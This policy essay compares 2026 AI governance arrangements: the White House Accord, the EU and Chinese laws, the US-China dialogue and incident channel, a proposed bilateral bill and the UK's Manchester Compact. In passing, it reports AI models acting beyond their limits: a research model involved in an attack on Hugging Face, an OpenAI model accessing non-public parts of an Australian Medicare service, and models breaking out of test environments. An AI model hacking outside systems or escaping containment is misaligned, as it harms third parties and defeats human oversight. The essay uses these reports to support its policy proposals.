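The Accord's controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking other systems. They apply during training as well as deployment, so on paper the Accord covers the research model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. The European and Chinese laws would not have covered that model.

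The accord does not say what result would stop a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or test method, so one company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one. The signatories promise to meet regularly to develop standards. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

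Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the Accord as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

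The US also has a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. Other countries can hardly rely on a review if they don't know what it tests for.

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Illinois passed the first US law requiring third-party safety auditors. A pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and reviews by independent verification organisations. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the package containing the bill would also override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. If Congress passed only the override, the US could end up with fewer binding audits than it has now.

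### The talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirm the two items in almost the same words, China in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and the United States in a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither document sets a standard for AI systems or mentions inspections.

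Trump did not want one. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Justice Department), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Afterwards, he said the US would not be "putting on brakes".

His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, sounded more ambitious. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could help both countries write better tests, though neither would have to use them.

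After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

China's published account is weaker. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents human control of AI only as something Xi called for and doesn't mention military decisions. The longer Chinese version by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The only joint commitment in either version that might cover AI is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries.

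Even Bessent's version would be hard to apply. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. An officer who approves 200 AI-chosen targets an hour is "involved", but has 18 seconds to consider each one.

In a clearer precedent, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before. The promise covers one kind of decision, so each side knows what it has promised, but neither can check whether the other is keeping its word.

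### Whether the incident channel would have helped

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two countries can use it without trusting each other, as long as they recognise that they share some weaknesses. If an AI system from one country attacked a power grid in the other, officials from the first country could quickly call to explain that nobody had ordered the attack.

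Earlier hotlines have a mixed record. The same article reports that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake. As of 17 November 2026, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the AI channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

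These details would have mattered in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble more than a month beforehand, but a channel between governments would have carried no warning unless OpenAI had first told the US government. Even after the attack, a rule requiring alerts only for damage in the other country might not have applied, because Hugging Face is an American company.

The two governments therefore need a rule for companies as well as one for themselves. For example, a developer could have 24 hours to report any unauthorised access to an outside system, and its government could have another 24 to decide whether to alert the other side. The two governments could test the rule on past cases, and a useful borderline one would be an incident in June when, EconoTimes reports, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service.

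### Two proposals

In September 2026, US Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley proposed a bill that would direct the administration to negotiate binding AI safeguards with China, according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*. The safeguards would cover model tests, independent audits, transparency, incident reports and verification. The talks would focus on loss of control, major cyber dangers, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

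It would also remove legal barriers that stop American safety experts from talking to Chinese ones, but forbid them to share trade secrets or sensitive security information. It would authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to develop common standards with outside experts.

The bill covers more of the six questions than any of the talks do, but it lists them as subjects to negotiate. China would still have to agree, and the bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. It has some political support beyond its sponsors. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports that 17 senators asked Trump to seek a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models.

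The UK's Manchester Compact is a proposal for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would rest on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

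The third could become the basis of a testing regime if the text specifies which experts are involved, how much access they get and what follows a bad result. The last is closer to a hope and would be hard to turn into a test. The UK is also offering other countries help from its AI Security Institute, which they could accept without waiting for the G20.

### The six questions answered

| Arrangement | Status | Standard | Who tests | Verification | Who certifies | What outsiders lose | After a breach |
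|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Binding law, with later start dates proposed | Detailed product requirements | Provider, or an outside body for some products | National authorities' checks | Provider or notified body | The right to sell in the EU | Fines, withdrawal |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Binding | Duties to assess and reduce risks, no pass mark | Provider; the AI Office can also test | Documents and AI Office evaluations | Nobody | The right to sell in the EU | Fines, withdrawal |
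| China's rules on public services | Binding | Mainly content and data, with pass marks | Provider or outside assessor | Filing and official checks | Cyberspace regulator registers the service | Access to the Chinese public | Warning, suspension, blocking |
| Bletchley testing, 2023 | Voluntary | None | Government institutes, if companies agreed | None | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Four layers of control, no pass mark | Company and its outside auditor | Audit of the controls | Nobody | Nothing | No legal penalty |
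| US–China dialogue and Shenzhen statements | Political statements | "Human control", undefined | Nobody | None | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing agreed |
| Liccardo–Kiley bill | Proposed | To be negotiated | Independent auditors, if China agrees | To be negotiated | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | Four broad guardrails | Independent experts | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

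The binding laws have penalties but either apply only within their own borders or take effect too late in a model's development. The Accord applies earlier but has no penalties, and the talks include both leading states but commit them to very little. Combining these arrangements would not produce a full regime, because each applies to different companies and systems. A Chinese laboratory that secretly trained a dangerous model for its own use would break none of the rules in the table.

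### Gaps that existing rules could fill

Outside testing is the easiest gap to close. The Accord, the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act all provide for independent reviewers, and the international testing network already has a guide to running tests. Without a treaty, the companies that signed the Accord could adopt the guide's methods at one of their regular meetings and choose auditors from a common list, though a public authority should control the list.

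The AI Act lets the EU authorise bodies in other countries to assess high-risk AI systems if it has an agreement with their governments. The EU could offer such agreements to Britain, Japan or Canada. Extending them to general-purpose models would require changing the law, since these models don't need a certificate.

China could add biological and cyber tests to its existing assessment, with much stricter pass marks than those for content. Its non-binding safety framework already lists many of the relevant risks, and the regulator can already keep a service off the market. This change would also make it more plausible for the United States to offer to recognise Chinese tests, or for China to offer to recognise American ones.

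The EU would find it harder to add a pass mark for frontier models. Companies would object to waiting for approval, and the AI Office would need enough skilled testers to avoid long delays. An easier first step would be for the AI Office to publish in advance which test results would lead it to order a model's withdrawal. A company that expected its model to fail would then have a reason to hold it back.

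Governments could extend their laws to training and internal use through domestic legislation alone. The Accord's wording shows that leading American companies will accept the principle, at least when there is no fine for violating it. Congress could copy the four layers into law, add a duty to stop and report when a model breaks out of its test environment, and set a penalty.

### Gaps that need a new bargain

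Changing domestic law won't let one state check another's secret projects. None of the arrangements allows international inspectors into a data centre or requires a government to account for its AI chips. The US and China would have to open their sites to each other, and each would want to know what it gets in return.

The drafters would also have to agree on how to treat military systems. The EU's law excludes them, and the Shenzhen understanding has no means of verification. An agreement could leave military systems out, as Trager and colleagues propose, but a state could then describe a forbidden training run as military. The drafters would need at least a rule on which data centres count as military and how much computing power they may hold.

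The EU and China each keep non-compliant products off their own markets, but neither penalises a country for having weak AI laws. Using market access to put pressure on a country that refuses to join would also require a bargain, in which the members agree to accept the trade losses together.

Chips are the main thing the US could offer China, and current policy makes such an offer less believable. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US introduced new limits on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that two Chinese ministries opposed the limits. The limits don't depend on whether Chinese models pass a safety test.

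China may also want American chips less than before. Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could buy under approved licences, while trying to build its own. TechRadar quotes him as saying the Chinese are "probably many years behind". If he is right, an offer of better chips could still attract China. But an offer of H200s alone might be worth little.

Penalties for the US or China would need a new bargain as well, since no country's domestic law can reach a foreign government.

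### Starting with a small group

A group of willing states could start soonest. The EU already has a binding law, and Britain, Japan, Canada and others have testing institutes that have worked together. They would only have to agree on common tests, recognise one another's results and refuse products that failed. The 22 leaders who signed the Finnish president's call have at least said they want to explore an institution for this.

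The group would have some power over companies that want to sell to its customers. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce roughly 30% of the world's economic output. If their share of AI sales is similar, it is just below the one third at which Country C joined in the easiest version of the earlier example. Adding one more large market could be enough to persuade some exporters.

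This route fails if the group makes rules for companies it can't inspect. Nearly all frontier developers are in the US and China. An American company could give the group's testers the version it plans to sell in Europe and keep a stronger one for internal use. It could also delay its European releases, and the group's voters might blame their own governments. The US government might threaten tariffs in response to the rules.

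### Starting with the United States and China

A deal between the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, would cover the systems that matter most. Only two countries' regulators would need to agree, and the other countries that could build frontier models depend heavily on American or Chinese suppliers. The two countries also have an official dialogue, so they don't need to create a new forum.

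The main obstacle is that the American president does not want to trade away a lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump saying the US leads by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and should not open up its technology. One recent study assumed a lead of about seven months. A president who overestimates the lead will ask for too much and may reject terms that would benefit the country.

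The two governments may also accept only measures that don't require them to give anything up. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness depends on who staffs it and how much priority each government gives it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the competition itself would change little. The newspaper also noted that the alert system has no role for companies.

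Other disputes could interrupt the talks. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the US over American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi also raised Taiwan at the Shenzhen meeting where he called for cooperation on AI. An agreement would be safer if it required inspections and incident alerts to continue during political disputes. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a related case for getting Washington and Beijing into the habit of talking before a crisis.

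### Starting with a broad forum

The G20 includes both leading AI powers and most large markets. An agreement there would look less like the work of a club of rich countries or a private deal between the two powers. Middle-sized countries could ask for computing power and help with testing in return for their support. The same rules would also cover many buyers.

The G20 decides by consensus, and its statements are not legally binding. If each of its 21 members independently had a 95% chance of accepting a demanding clause, the chance that all would accept it would be 34%, compared with 90% for two states. Governments influence one another, which may raise or lower that chance. Negotiators usually get everyone to agree by weakening the clause.

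The US position makes this more likely. At a summit in India in February 2026, the head of the American delegation promoted the "rejection of global governance" for AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Bletchley summit had a milder form of the same problem, since all the countries signed general principles but only a smaller group made the arrangement for testing.

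### Combining the routes

The routes can be pursued together, and they have different weaknesses. A small group doesn't need American or Chinese permission to write tests and build a market for systems that pass them. But only the United States and China can decide how to verify each other's secret projects. A broad forum is better suited to spreading rules that already work than to writing new ones.

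It would therefore be sensible for the small group to start on common tests now, while the US and China define reportable incidents and try out verification equipment on a site that holds no important secrets. The main risk is that the US and China use the small group's work as an excuse to do nothing themselves. Publishing how often American and Chinese developers refuse to submit their models would make that excuse harder to use.

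Britain could apply this order to the Manchester Compact. If it asks all the members to endorse the AI Security Institute's new standards at the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026, it will probably have to remove any pass marks. It would do better to get several testing institutes to adopt the standards first, use them on real models, and bring the results to the G20 in 2027.
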